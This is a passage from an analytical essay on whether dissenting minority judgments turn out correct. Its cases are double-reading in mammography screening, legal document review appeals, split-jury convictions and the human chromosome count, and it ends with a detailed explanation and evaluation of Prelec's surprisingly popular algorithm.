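Women with dismissed cases did have a higher risk than women whom both readers had scored as normal. Of the 437,096 women in that second group, 735 developed an interval cancer. The odds ratio divides the odds of an interval cancer in one group by the odds in the other:

$$\frac{117/30{,}125}{735/436{,}361}\approx 2.3$$

Adjusted for age and for whether it was the woman's first screening, the ratio was 2.4 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.9). The absolute rate rose from 1.7 to 3.9 per 1,000 women.

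A ratio of 2.4 doesn't mean that the meetings overlooked 117 tumours. At the ordinary rate, about 51 of the women with dismissed cases would have developed an interval cancer, which leaves an excess of about 66, and even those may not have been overlooked. Women who had been recalled, tested and cleared also had raised odds of an interval cancer, at 1.8 times those of women with two normal scores, even though doctors had already investigated their suspicious findings. Some women may have breasts that are more likely to look suspicious and more likely to develop cancer.

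The interval cancers in the comparison also provide little evidence about dissent, because both readers had scored 735 of the 911 cases (81%) as normal.

### Whether the tumour was there to be seen

When a reader raised a suspicion and the woman later had cancer, the suspicion may have been about something else. Martiniussen and colleagues compared women rather than breasts, so the cancer may even have been in the other breast. They cite an earlier Norwegian review of interval cancers in women whom doctors had recalled and then cleared. Only 42.9% of those women had been recalled because of the finding that later proved to be cancer.

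Other tumours are too small to see at screening, or develop entirely between two visits. For *True and missed interval cancer in organized mammographic screening* (2021), panels of five radiologists reviewed the screening mammograms of 1,010 Norwegian women with interval cancers. They saw no sign of cancer at screening in 35% of cases, and in another 13% the cancer didn't show on a mammogram even at diagnosis. They found faint or non-specific signs in 28% and obvious ones in 24%. The cancers that were not visible at screening tended to appear late, on average 16 months afterwards.

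Even 24% may overstate what a careful reader would have caught, because the panels knew where each tumour was later found. Reviewers who know the outcome generally class more cancers as missed. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a stricter test, in which five radiologists re-read 110 negative examinations of women later diagnosed with cancer, before seeing the diagnostic images. All five scored both breasts as normal in 53 of the examinations.

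The problem persists with newer equipment such as tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers to reduce the overlap of tissue that can hide a tumour. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers that followed this kind of screening. They found obvious signs in 17% and nothing that warranted a recall in 41%.

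Unlike these reviews, *Film reading in the East Midlands Breast Screening Programme* (2014) compares women whom at least one reader had wanted to recall with women whom neither had, among 268,067 English women. Between 6.1 and 7.7 per 1,000 in the first group later had an interval cancer, against 2.9 per 1,000 in the second. The study classed 10.9% of the interval cancers in the first group as false negatives, compared with 4.1% in the second. An interval cancer was therefore more likely to have been detectable at screening if a reader had wanted a recall, but in about nine in ten of these cases the study did not count the screening result as a miss.

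About 11 of the 97 Norwegian readers were correct minorities if 10.9% of them had seen the tumour, and about 42 if 42.9% had. These estimates are rough because both percentages come from other groups of women, and reviewers in different programmes differ on when a faint sign counts as a missed cancer.

### Other screening programmes

An earlier Norwegian study, *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009), covers 1,033,870 screenings. It also happens to report 117 interval cancers after dismissal, but out of more dismissals and more interval cancers overall.

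| | *Screening-detected breast cancers* | Martiniussen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Screenings | 1,033,870 | 487,118 |
| Cancers found at screening | 5,611 | 3,024 |
| Of these, scored normal by one reader | 1,326 (23.6%) | 697 (23.0%) |
| Cases dismissed at consensus | 40,312 (3.9%) | 30,242 (6.2%) |
| Interval cancers after dismissal | 117 | 117 |
| Per 1,000 dismissals | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Share of all interval cancers | 6.5% | 12.8% |

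The share of screening cancers that one reader scored as normal hardly changed, although the earlier study used mainly film and the later one digital images. The share of interval cancers that followed a dismissal doubled. Much of this increase arose because the later meetings dismissed 6.2% of all screenings, up from 3.9%, so more of the women who developed cancer would have had a dismissal anyway. The number of interval cancers per dismissal also rose, but by less.

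In the earlier study, specks of calcium were the only sign in 24.9% of the cancers that only one reader flagged, compared with 17.7% of those that both flagged.

In England, *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined a year of results for 805,206 women at 33 centres. At least one reader wanted to recall 49,857 of them, and arbitration cut the number to 32,863. Screening found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had detected. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Norway's 23%, which also includes cancers that only the first reader had flagged. The English count covers only cancers found at screening, so it can't show how many of the overruled readers were right.

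As in Norway, the cancers that only one reader saw were smaller and less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. Earlier detection should help some of these women, but not those whose tumours would never have caused trouble. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that the study's team considers the clinical value of finding the extra cancers debatable.

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, reanalysed 401,682 of the English cases, excluding those in which the second reader had known the first reader's opinion. They counted any cancer diagnosed up to and including the next screening. Cancer was diagnosed in 25.7% of the women both readers wanted to recall, 4.8% (680 of 14,262) of those only one reader wanted to recall, and 0.8% of those neither did. When only one reader wanted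 a recall, that reader was therefore wrong about 95% of the time, but these women were still about six times as likely to have cancer as those neither reader wanted to recall.

A suspicion raised by only one reader was more reliable when readers had an earlier mammogram for comparison, which can show whether a shadow is new. On repeat screenings, 6.3% of these suspicions preceded a cancer diagnosis, compared with 2.4% on first screenings.

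The same tables show that the readers' errors were correlated. Each reader wanted to recall about 4% of the women who turned out not to have cancer. If those false alarms had been independent, both readers would have wanted to recall the same healthy woman in about 660 cases, but they did so in 9,416. Presumably the same harmless shadows often look suspicious to anyone trained as a radiologist.

### Running the arbitration again

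With most interval cancers, it is hard to know whether the tumour was visible when the panel overruled the dissenter. Cancers that doctors confirmed straight after screening avoid this difficulty. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested AI, but it also repeated the arbitration for cases read by two humans. The researchers used the readers' original opinions on 45,602 women from two London centres and had new pairs of readers decide the cases that needed arbitration.

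The clinics had found cancer in 352 of these women at the time, and at least one original reader had flagged each of them. The new pairs would have dismissed 26. Any reader who had been alone in flagging one of those 26 would therefore have become a correct minority in the repeat. The original readers had also flagged 21 of 136 women who later had an interval cancer, and the new pairs chose to recall 8 of them. Whether a correct suspicion leads to recall thus depends partly on who reviews it.

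Counting cancers found at the original screening, between screenings and at the next one, the new pairs dismissed 56 women whom at least one reader had correctly flagged. They also dismissed roughly 2,300 women who did not develop cancer within the 39-month follow-up, or about 41 for each of the 56. Some of the 56 had been flagged by both readers, because one of the centres sends cases to arbitration when both readers recommend recall as well as when they disagree. The new pairs also knew that no patient's care depended on their decisions, which may have influenced those decisions.

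### Chest scans and drug trials

Outside breast screening, the samples are much smaller. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals*, published in September 2026, covers 60 patients whose chest CT scans were read at one hospital and then at a larger referral hospital. Both hospitals used Lung-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a lung finding looks. The two readings put 30 patients in different categories, and in 21 cases the difference was large enough to change the recommended follow-up substantially.

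In 19 of the 21 large disagreements, the first hospital had suspected cancer and the referral hospital saw little or nothing to worry about. None of those patients was diagnosed with lung cancer during the available follow-up. In the other two, the first hospital had diagnosed an infection, which later proved to be cancer. The outcomes favoured the referral hospital in all 21 cases, though the follow-up may have been too short to reveal slow-growing tumours. There was no majority because each side had one reading. In a dataset with two readings from hospitals like the first and one from the referral hospital, the better reading could easily have been outvoted.

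Cancer drug trials also use two readers, who decide independently from repeated scans whether a patient's tumours have grown enough to count as progression. *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?* reports that adjudicators rejected 55.6% of the progressions that only one reader had detected. But an adjudicator's rejection is one more opinion, and in about half of the disagreements the other reader later reported progression too. The delay was a single cycle of scans in 80% of these cases, so some of the lone readers may have just detected progression sooner.

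## Legal and scientific labels that a minority got right

Legal labels can rarely be checked against a later event, whereas doctors can often wait to see whether a tumour appears. This is partly because "right" can mean several things in law. A juror who votes to acquit is right in the plainest sense if DNA later shows that somebody else committed the crime. A reviewer who marks an email as relevant to a lawsuit is right in a weaker sense if the senior lawyer on the case agrees. A lawyer who defends an unpopular reading of the law is right in another sense if a court later adopts it, which may take years.

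How the law is read depends on who decides and when. Louisiana and Oregon used to let 10 of 12 jurors convict a defendant of most serious crimes. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional but left open whether people already convicted by a split jury should get new trials. In January 2022 a Louisiana appeal court ruled that the decision did apply to past convictions, as a law office that represents prisoners notes in Innocence Project New Orleans' *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2022). That October the state's supreme court declined to grant new trials, which affected around 1,500 cases according to The Lens' *Split-jury verdicts*. Oregon, by contrast, invalidated nearly 500 convictions, FindLaw reports. A lawyer who thought that old verdicts should be overturned would have agreed with a Louisiana court in January and disagreed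 with the state's highest court in October, although nothing about the trials had changed.

A minority is clearly correct in only one of the three senses, when a fact established later confirms its label. A ruling is binding, but it is also the opinion of one judge or the vote of several.

Legal datasets often contain little dissent to examine. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work on explaining predicted court outcomes relied on a single expert's annotations, even though lawyers may assess the facts of a case differently. When several people label legal texts, they disagree fairly often. In *I beg to differ*, Braun examined 29 publications and found an average kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement is error and some is interpretation. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* describes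 an attempt to separate the two by having an arbiter correct the labels and having raters label the same texts twice.

### Appeals in a mock lawsuit

In American civil lawsuits, each side can request documents from the other, and reviewers label each file as relevant to a request or not. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes an exercise that simulated this work using 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron. (TREC is the Text Retrieval Conference, a US government programme for comparing search methods.) For each of seven requests, on subjects from commodity deals to fantasy football, a senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant, and competing teams tried to find every relevant email.

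Law students, contract lawyers and other reviewers then labelled a sample of 49,285 documents, with one reviewer per document. Teams could appeal against any label they thought was wrong, and the senior lawyer made the final decision. The teams appealed against 2,976 labels, and the senior lawyers overturned 2,652 of them (89%), according to Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*. They overturned 29% of the "relevant" labels but only 2.6% of the far more numerous "not relevant" ones. By the corrected labels, the reviewers had missed about 22% of the relevant documents in the sample.

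A team disagreed with one reviewer, and one senior lawyer sided with the team. Nobody voted, so the appellants weren't a minority in the strict sense. But without the appeals, the reviewers' labels would have become the reference standard, and the teams' scores against those labels were very different from their final scores. Teams that appealed against more of the labels they disagreed with improved their scores more. Hedin and colleagues caution that the teams that understood a request best may simply have been better at both searching and appealing.

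Some of the disagreements were clearly errors. One reviewer marked 64% of a batch as relevant, while the other batches on the same request averaged 9%. The request concerned a type of commodity deal, but the reviewer had also accepted emails about football, apparently believing that the job was to look for all seven subjects at once. The organisers discarded the batch.

### Whether the reviewers were wrong or just disagreed

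People can disagree about questions that have definite answers, as Grossman and Cormack showed with a game. Low agreement among reviewers therefore can't establish that relevance is a matter of opinion, which is how lawyers had explained it. Eleven volunteers, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 printed letter T's and picked out the ones that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Every T's height differed from its width by more than 5%, so each question had a definite answer, yet the volunteers produced nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

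Grossman and Cormack don't tally the votes, but the players' answers and scores together show that nine of the T's were taller. A majority vote would have found six of the nine and picked none of the others. Its accuracy would have been 88%, against 75% for the average player. Measuring the T's with a ruler proves that a minority was right about the three that the majority missed. Five of the eleven players had the right answer on each of two of these T's, and only three did on the third.

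One of those three players had called 22 of the 25 T's taller and came last in the game. The best player's only mistake was on this T. Being in a correct minority once is therefore weak evidence of a rater's skill.

The relevance of an email can't be measured directly, so Grossman and Cormack re-read about 620 of the documents on which a senior lawyer had overruled a reviewer. They judged the senior lawyer clearly right on nearly 90% of these documents and clearly wrong on about 5%. They considered about 5% arguable, though they had expected mostly borderline cases.

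One of the clear cases came from a request for documents about destroying evidence, where "rip it to shreds" was a figure of speech. An arguable case came from the football request and contained a whimsical remark about football on television. The guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they mentioned a specific player, team or game, and it wasn't obvious whether the remark was a joke or referred to a particular game.

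Grossman and Cormack, who made these judgments, had a stake in the exercise. Grossman had been one of the seven senior lawyers. Cormack had competed, and his university's team had appealed about half of the labels that were eventually overturned. They acknowledge that they were not independent, and they published the documents so that others could check.

Grossman and Cormack also ran one blind test of a senior lawyer, Grossman herself. Cormack had clearly disagreed with her ruling on one document and thought that nine others were arguable. Grossman re-read all ten without seeing the earlier labels. She stood by five of her rulings, reversed three and called two arguable. Each reversal restored the label of the reviewer she had originally overruled. These were among the hardest documents in her set, so she would presumably have changed her mind less often on the rest.

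The senior lawyer's role makes it harder to claim that the successful appellants were right. Hedin and colleagues say that this lawyer could consider legal strategy and tactics when deciding what was relevant, and most teams could consult the lawyer for up to ten hours before submitting their results. Some appeals may have succeeded because a team had learned what this lawyer wanted. That is a useful skill in litigation, but a different lawyer might have upheld the original label.

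The 89% success rate isn't the reviewers' error rate, because teams chose which labels to appeal and the sample already over-represented documents on which the teams disagreed. Mistakes that no team appealed stayed in the dataset. On the request about financial analysts, one of the two teams made no appeals and the other made few. None of the 6,860 "not relevant" labels for that request changed, and Hedin and colleagues regard its results as unreliable.

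### Jurors who would not convict

A criminal jury decides what happened, so later evidence can sometimes show that an outvoted juror was right. Innocence Project New Orleans counted 70 exonerations in Louisiana's state courts up to February 2022. The law allowed split verdicts in 39 of those cases, and at least 20 of the convictions came from split juries.

An earlier brief by Innocence Project New Orleans (2020) describes 15 of them. Travis Hayes was 17 when police arrested him as the getaway driver in a fatal robbery. The jury heard that DNA from the gunman's ski mask matched neither Hayes nor his supposed accomplice, and still voted ten to two to convict. The DNA later turned out to belong to another man, who had boasted about the killing. Archie Williams spent 36 years in prison for rape, although his jury knew that bloody fingerprints at the scene were not his. In 2019 a new FBI database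 matched the prints to a serial rapist.

The dissenters in those two trials had strong physical evidence in front of them, unlike the jury that convicted Royal Clark of robbing a Burger King by ten votes to two. An examiner had declared the fingerprints on the robber's cup unusable, and better methods linked them to someone else only years later. Clark's two dissenters may have noticed that some of the witnesses' descriptions didn't fit him. Sometimes there was no crime at all. In *I spent 22 years in prison for a crime that never happened* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), a man convicted by ten jurors describes how his accuser finally confessed to inventing the robbery.

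Some exonerations show less clearly that the minority was right. Catina Curley had shot her husband, and the dispute was over whether the killing was justified. Eleven of the twelve jurors convicted her. At a second trial, a judge heard expert evidence about the effects of his abuse and acquitted her. The lone dissenter's vote matched that ruling, but the judge had more evidence. Wilson (2018), in *Exonerations Raise Questions About Oregon's Controversial Jury System*, reports two Oregon cases that ended in the same year. Prosecutors dropped one because the alleged victim had lied about key facts. They dropped the other because of a prosecutor's misconduct, which can make a conviction unfair without settling whether the defendant committed the crime.

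A vote to acquit means that a juror has a reasonable doubt about guilt, which can be justified even if the defendant committed the crime. As with the enlarged heart, whether the minority was right depends on whether the label describes the evidence or the underlying fact.

Split verdicts accounted for 20 of the 39 exonerations, but concluding that they are less reliable than unanimous ones would require knowing how often Louisiana's juries split in all the cases where they could. If they split about half the time, one would expect 20 out of 39 even if split verdicts were no less reliable. The count also depends on which prisoners get lawyers. Louisiana provides a lawyer after conviction to people sentenced to death, whose juries had to be unanimous, so mistaken unanimous verdicts are more likely to come to light than they otherwise would be.

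The exonerations are even weaker evidence of how often dissenting jurors are right, because nobody reopens a case to prove that a dissenter was wrong. In 2020 about 1,558 people were in Louisiana prisons on final split verdicts. Innocence Project New Orleans estimated that between 51 and 97 of them were innocent, using wrongful-conviction rates of 3.3% to 6.2% from studies of other prisoners. If so, the dissenters were wrong about the facts, or at least doubted the guilt of a guilty person, in well over nine cases out of ten. But the estimate assumes, without testing it, that people convicted by split juries are no more likely to be innocent than the prisoners in those studies. The organisation's files contained 100 split-verdict cases with signs of innocence, so its best guess was slightly higher.

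The rule also affected Black jurors' votes more than white jurors' votes. Louisiana adopted it in 1898 to make Black jurors' votes meaningless. In the exoneration cases known by 2020, Innocence Project New Orleans identified 11 dissents among 45 votes by Black jurors and 7 among 94 by white jurors. These totals count one jury three times because it convicted three men together. Counting that jury once leaves 8 dissents among 39 Black jurors (21%) and 7 among 76 white jurors (9%). The numbers are small, and the race of many jurors is unknown.

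Prosecutors defended split verdicts as a way to avoid hung juries, which can't agree on a verdict. Louisiana has since held more than a thousand jury trials under a unanimity rule, and the rate of hung juries has not changed, according to NCJA's *In Louisiana, move to unanimous verdicts hasn't resulted in more mistrials*. Some holdouts must now be either persuading the other jurors or giving in, but the rate of hung juries doesn't show which.

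### How 48 chromosomes became 46

Scientific disputes sometimes end more cleanly, when a better method lets everyone see the answer. Human cells have 46 chromosomes, but for more than 30 years biologists believed they had 48.

Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, reports that late nineteenth-century estimates of the human chromosome number ranged from 16 to 38. In 1912 Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 in men and 48 in women. Theophilus Painter then found the small Y chromosome that de Winiwarter had missed, and settled on 48 for both sexes. Painter noted in 1923 that the best cells showed only 46, but he kept the count of 48. At least 40 later studies agreed with that count.

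Painter worked from thin slices of testis, in which chromosomes are crowded together. In *Painter karyotype*, Carr (2020) attributes the two extra chromosomes in Painter's count to a narrow point in one pair, which made that pair look like two pairs joined end to end.

An accident in 1952 made chromosomes easier to count. According to Memorial University, a technician in T. C. Hsu's laboratory washed some cells in distilled water instead of salt solution, and the cells swelled, which let the chromosomes drift apart. But Ferguson-Smith notes that Hsu still miscounted them, as did two other scientists who independently discovered the effect that year.

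Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan improved the method in Sweden. *The Chromosome Number of Man* (Tjio and Levan, 1956) describes how they grew lung cells from four human embryos, which gave them loose dividing cells instead of slices of tissue. They added colchicine, a drug that halts cell division when the chromosomes are short and compact. Hsu's method tended to blur the outlines of the chromosomes, so Tjio and Levan cut the swelling step to a minute or two. Finally, they pressed the cells gently under glass to spread the chromosomes in one plane without scattering them. They squashed some cells one at a time under the microscope, watching to make sure no chromosomes escaped.

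Tjio and Levan counted 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 cells. The other four were doubtful and seemed to have 47 or 48, perhaps because a stray chromosome from elsewhere had been pressed into the group. They also set aside many cells with fewer than 46 because they looked damaged. Those counts were too low to help the case for 48, so discarding them did not bias the result against it.

The new method showed the chromosomes so clearly that prior belief had less influence on the count. Levan had earlier found a cell with 48 chromosomes in another culture and assumed that this was the normal number. Tjio and Levan looked back at Hsu's published photographs and thought that one excellent picture fitted 46 better than 48. They still would not extend their result to humans in general until someone had checked the cells that form sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton soon confirmed the count of 46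 in human germ cells.

The forty studies that agreed on the wrong number weren't independent checks, because the scientists faced the same technical difficulties and knew which answer to expect. The shared expectation also hid dissent. Tjio and Levan mention a team that had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in liver cells from embryos the previous spring, but paused its work because it couldn't find all 48. Neither this team nor Painter published 46 as the answer, so anyone tallying published opinions would have missed them. The same could happen in a labelling project if raters know the expected answer and record it instead of what they see.

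### Why famous cases give no rate

People retell stories like this one because the dissenters were right, and the retelling can make the dissenters seem surer than they were. In Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes*, the liver team was convinced Painter had miscounted but for some reason decided not to publish. Tjio and Levan wrote at the time that the team thought it was failing to find two chromosomes.

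Other scientists use the story to support their own unpopular views. *The reversal of human phylogeny* proposes that modern humans evolved outside Africa and later returned there. Its appendix compares the standard view, that our species originated in Africa, with the old belief that humans have 48 chromosomes. The comparison shows that a long-held consensus can be wrong, but it provides no evidence about where humans evolved.

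Readers can learn little from such stories about how often dissenters are right. Suppose, as a made-up example, that dissenters are right in 50 of 1,000 disputes (5%), and that writers retell 90% of the cases in which the dissenter was right but only 1% of those in which the dissenter was wrong. Readers will then hear about 45 correct dissenters and 9 or 10 mistaken ones, so about 83% of the dissenters they read about will have been right. If dissenters were right in 200 of the disputes (20%), that figure would rise only to about 96%.

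To estimate how often dissenters are right, researchers have to choose a set of disputes before anyone knows how they will turn out, then check all of them, including those in which the dissenter seems to have been wrong. The Norwegian breast-screening studies come fairly close to this, because they followed women whose cases had been dismissed at a meeting, whether or not cancer appeared. Grossman and Cormack re-read only documents on which an appeal had succeeded, and exoneration counts leave out every conviction that still stands.

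## The surprisingly popular algorithm

Evidence such as a tumour, a fingerprint match or a clearer view of the chromosomes eventually settled the disputes described so far, but most disputed labels never get such a check. Prelec and colleagues, who found that majority votes of art professionals undervalued expensive works, propose a way to find a correct minority using only each rater's answers and one further estimate.

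Each rater answers the question and also makes a vote prediction, an estimate of how other raters will answer it. The algorithm averages all the raters' predictions and selects the surprisingly popular answer, the one whose share of the votes is larger than its average predicted share, even if few people chose it. With two possible answers, the votes and the predictions each add up to 100%, so exactly one answer is surprisingly popular unless the actual and predicted shares are equal.

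Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city, so they answer yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg answer no, but they also realise that many others will get it wrong. Both groups predict a large yes vote, and the actual yes vote falls short of it. The surprisingly popular answer is no, which is correct. Real respondents did much the same with Seattle: 68% said it was the capital of Washington State, but the average prediction was 89%. (The capital is Olympia.)

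### Two questions with identical votes

Prelec and colleagues show what the predictions add by comparing the Philadelphia question with "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?", whose correct answer is yes. In their idealised model, two-thirds of people vote yes on each question. For both questions, the yes voters think they have a 2/3 chance of being right, and the no voters think they have a 5/6 chance.

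In the model, each question has two possible worlds, one in which yes is correct and one in which no is correct. Everyone knows how likely each world was at the outset and what share of people would vote yes in each, but not which world they are in. Each person has one piece of private evidence, which determines their vote.

For Philadelphia, the starting chance that yes is correct is 7/12. If it were correct, 20/21 of people would vote yes, and if not, 2/3 would. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter's confidence is

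$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The same calculation for a no voter gives 5/6. To predict the vote, each person averages the two possible yes shares, weighting each by how likely they now think that world is. A yes voter predicts a yes share of (2/3)(20/21) + (1/3)(2/3) = 6/7, and a no voter predicts (1/6)(20/21) + (5/6)(2/3) = 5/7. Since two-thirds of the crowd are yes voters, the average prediction is

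$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{6}{7}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{5}{7}=\frac{17}{21}\approx 81\%$$

The actual yes share is 67%, so no is surprisingly popular.

For Columbia, the starting chance of yes is only 1/3, and people would vote yes less often in either world. The same steps give an average predicted yes share of 42%. The actual share is again 67%, so this time yes is surprisingly popular.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
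|---|---|---|
| Starting chance that yes is correct | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes share if yes is correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes share if no is correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual yes share | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes share that yes voters predict | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Yes share that no voters predict | 5/7 | 1/4 |
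| Average predicted yes share | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence ratings are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only those data must give the same answer to both and be wrong about one. Weighting votes by confidence gives yes a total of 4/9 and no a total of 5/18, so that rule answers yes to both and gets Philadelphia wrong. A rule that chooses the answer with the more confident supporters gets Columbia wrong, because it answers no to both.

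Prelec and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any pattern of votes and confidence, one can construct starting probabilities and vote rates that make any chosen answer correct. Votes and confidence ratings don't show how people would have voted if the truth had been different. A 67% yes vote is low if it would have been 95% had the truth been different, and high if it would have been 17%. The vote predictions provide this comparison.

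### What the theorem assumes

With two possible answers, the algorithm is certain to select the correct one in an infinitely large crowd of ideal respondents. This theorem assumes that each person's evidence depends only on which answer is correct and is otherwise independent of everyone else's. Everyone must know the starting probability of each answer and how common each kind of evidence would be if that answer were correct. They must also reason by Bayes' rule, report honestly and vote for an answer when its probability passes a common cut-off, which need not be one half. At least some people must vote for the wrong answer.

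In the proof, a vote for an answer counts as evidence for it, so the correct answer gets a larger share of votes than it would if it were wrong. Each voter's prediction is a weighted average of those two shares, so nobody predicts more than the actual share, and anyone with doubts predicts less. The average prediction for the correct answer is therefore too low. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021), which adapts the method to voters with a stake in the outcome, states the result as an ordering of four numbers. For the yes vote on Philadelphia, these are, from lowest to highest, the share if yes is wrong (67%), the no voters' prediction (71%), the yes voters' prediction (86%) and the share if yes is right (95%).

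Real people don't reason this exactly, but the algorithm can still work when they depart from the ideal in some ways. For example, respondents might predict the vote only for the world they think more likely. On the Philadelphia question, this raises the average predicted yes vote from 81% to 86%, so the algorithm still picks no.

Other respondents may have no idea what people think and predict a 50:50 split. If everyone did this, the surprisingly popular answer would be the majority's, as the economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. If only some do, they pull the average prediction towards 50%. On the Philadelphia question, the algorithm would still overrule the majority as long as fewer than 46% of respondents, spread evenly over both sides, did this.

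Vote predictions can't reveal a lesion that doesn't show on the X-ray. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the algorithm finds the answer best supported by the evidence available to the crowd. That answer may be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, several can beat their predictions at once. Prelec and colleagues therefore give each answer a score and select the highest. Let *f<sub>k</sub>* be the share of people who voted for answer *k*, and let *g*(*i* | *k*) be the share that those voters predicted, on average, for answer *i*. The score of answer *k* is

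$$V(k)=f_k\sum_i\frac{g(i\mid k)}{g(k\mid i)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the sum equals one divided by the share of votes expected for answer *k* before anyone knew which world was real. The score is therefore the actual share divided by the expected share. On the Philadelphia question, the expected yes share is 5/6, so yes scores (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.8 and no scores (1/3)/(1/6) = 2.

This version also assumes that people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than people who vote for any other answer do. That assumption can fail. Suppose the first of three answers is correct. Its voters give it a 40% chance, while the second answer's voters give the first answer 45% and their own 55%. The second group is better informed about the truth but votes for the wrong answer, which the formula then selects.

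Predictions are much harder to collect when people rank several items. Four items can be put in 24 orders, and few people could predict what share of others would choose each one. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) ask for much less in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* In their most detailed format, each person ranks four items and names the ranking they expect to be most common. The method then breaks each ranking into six comparisons between pairs of items and selects the surprisingly popular answer to each.

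Hosseini and colleagues first circulated this work in 2021, and the journal version appeared in August 2026. They tested the method on 720 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants ranked countries by population, films by box-office takings and paintings by auction price. Their votes and predictions were each about as accurate as random guesses, but the two combined were considerably more accurate. The method recovered the full ranking better than six standard voting rules, which used three times as many votes but no predictions. It was also better at picking the top country and the top film, but not the top painting.

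The researchers used 15 questions with known answers to choose the two numerical settings needed to turn a predicted ranking into percentages. The original algorithm needs no such questions. A follow-up, *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024), handles longer lists by asking each person to rank and predict only a few of the items.

### Paying for honest answers

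Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, uses the same two questions to set how much to pay each respondent. The surprisingly popular algorithm uses them to choose an answer and does not require paying anyone.

Respondents earn points for predicting the vote accurately. They also score the logarithm of the ratio between their own answer's actual share of the vote and its predicted share. On the Philadelphia question this ratio is about 1.8 for "no" and 0.8 for "yes", so people who voted "no" gain points and people who voted "yes" lose them. If everyone else is honest, respondents maximise their expected score by being honest too. Prelec and colleagues suggest using this scoring where people might try to manipulate the result, for example by predicting a dishonestly low vote for the answer they want to win.

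*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that paying people to predict others' answers rewards coordination, which produces the truth only if looking for the truth is the easiest way to coordinate. Its example is someone who knows from detailed legal history that a state's rightful capital isn't the city in the usual records. If others will rely on those records, this person has a reason to do the same. Paying annotators mainly for accurate predictions could therefore discourage the dissent that a project hopes to find. The post suggests making coordination harder by keeping participants apart, giving them little time and phrasing questions in unusual ways.

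### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the algorithm on 490 items. Three groups of 32 to 51 people each judged whether the largest city in each of the 50 states was its capital. Another 39 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions. The remaining items came from the art-pricing studies and from dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions.

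Overall, the algorithm made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It made 48% fewer errors than majority voting on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia. The trivia respondents seem to have had little idea how others would answer. On 81% of those questions, the average predicted vote split was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When predictions are that close to an even split, the algorithm rarely overrules the majority.

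The lesion study is the closest to expert labelling. It used 80 images of lesions, half benign and half malignant, all with biopsy results. Twenty-five dermatologists, with an average of 10.5 years of experience, each judged 60 of the images and predicted their colleagues' opinions on an eleven-point scale, from complete agreement that a lesion was benign to complete agreement that it was malignant. Measured by kappa, the algorithm matched the biopsies better than majority voting or either confidence-based method, and it also outperformed those methods in every other study. However, a single set of 80 images is only modest evidence for using the algorithm in a clinic.

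The choice of questions also favoured the algorithm. The researchers chose trivia questions so that the majority in a pilot study was wrong on about half of them. The state-capital questions all named the largest city, the most tempting wrong answer. In an ordinary dataset the majority is wrong much less often, so the algorithm has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule a majority that was right.

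Even if the method works as intended, a small study may not show it. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents who were individually right 75% of the time. Majority voting was right 86% of the time, and the surprisingly popular algorithm was almost always right in large crowds. But with 50 questions and 30 respondents, only about 40% of the simulated studies found a statistically significant advantage for the algorithm.

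### Predicting games and elections

Later tests by other researchers found much smaller gains. Lee, Danileiko and Vi asked people to predict all 256 regular-season games of the 2017 American football season. About 100 people took part each week, but the main analysis used only those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, about 18 a week on average. The study first reported that the algorithm had predicted 174 games correctly and the majority 172.5, counting a tied vote as half a correct prediction. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrects a coding error and lowers the algorithm's figure to 170, slightly below the majority's.

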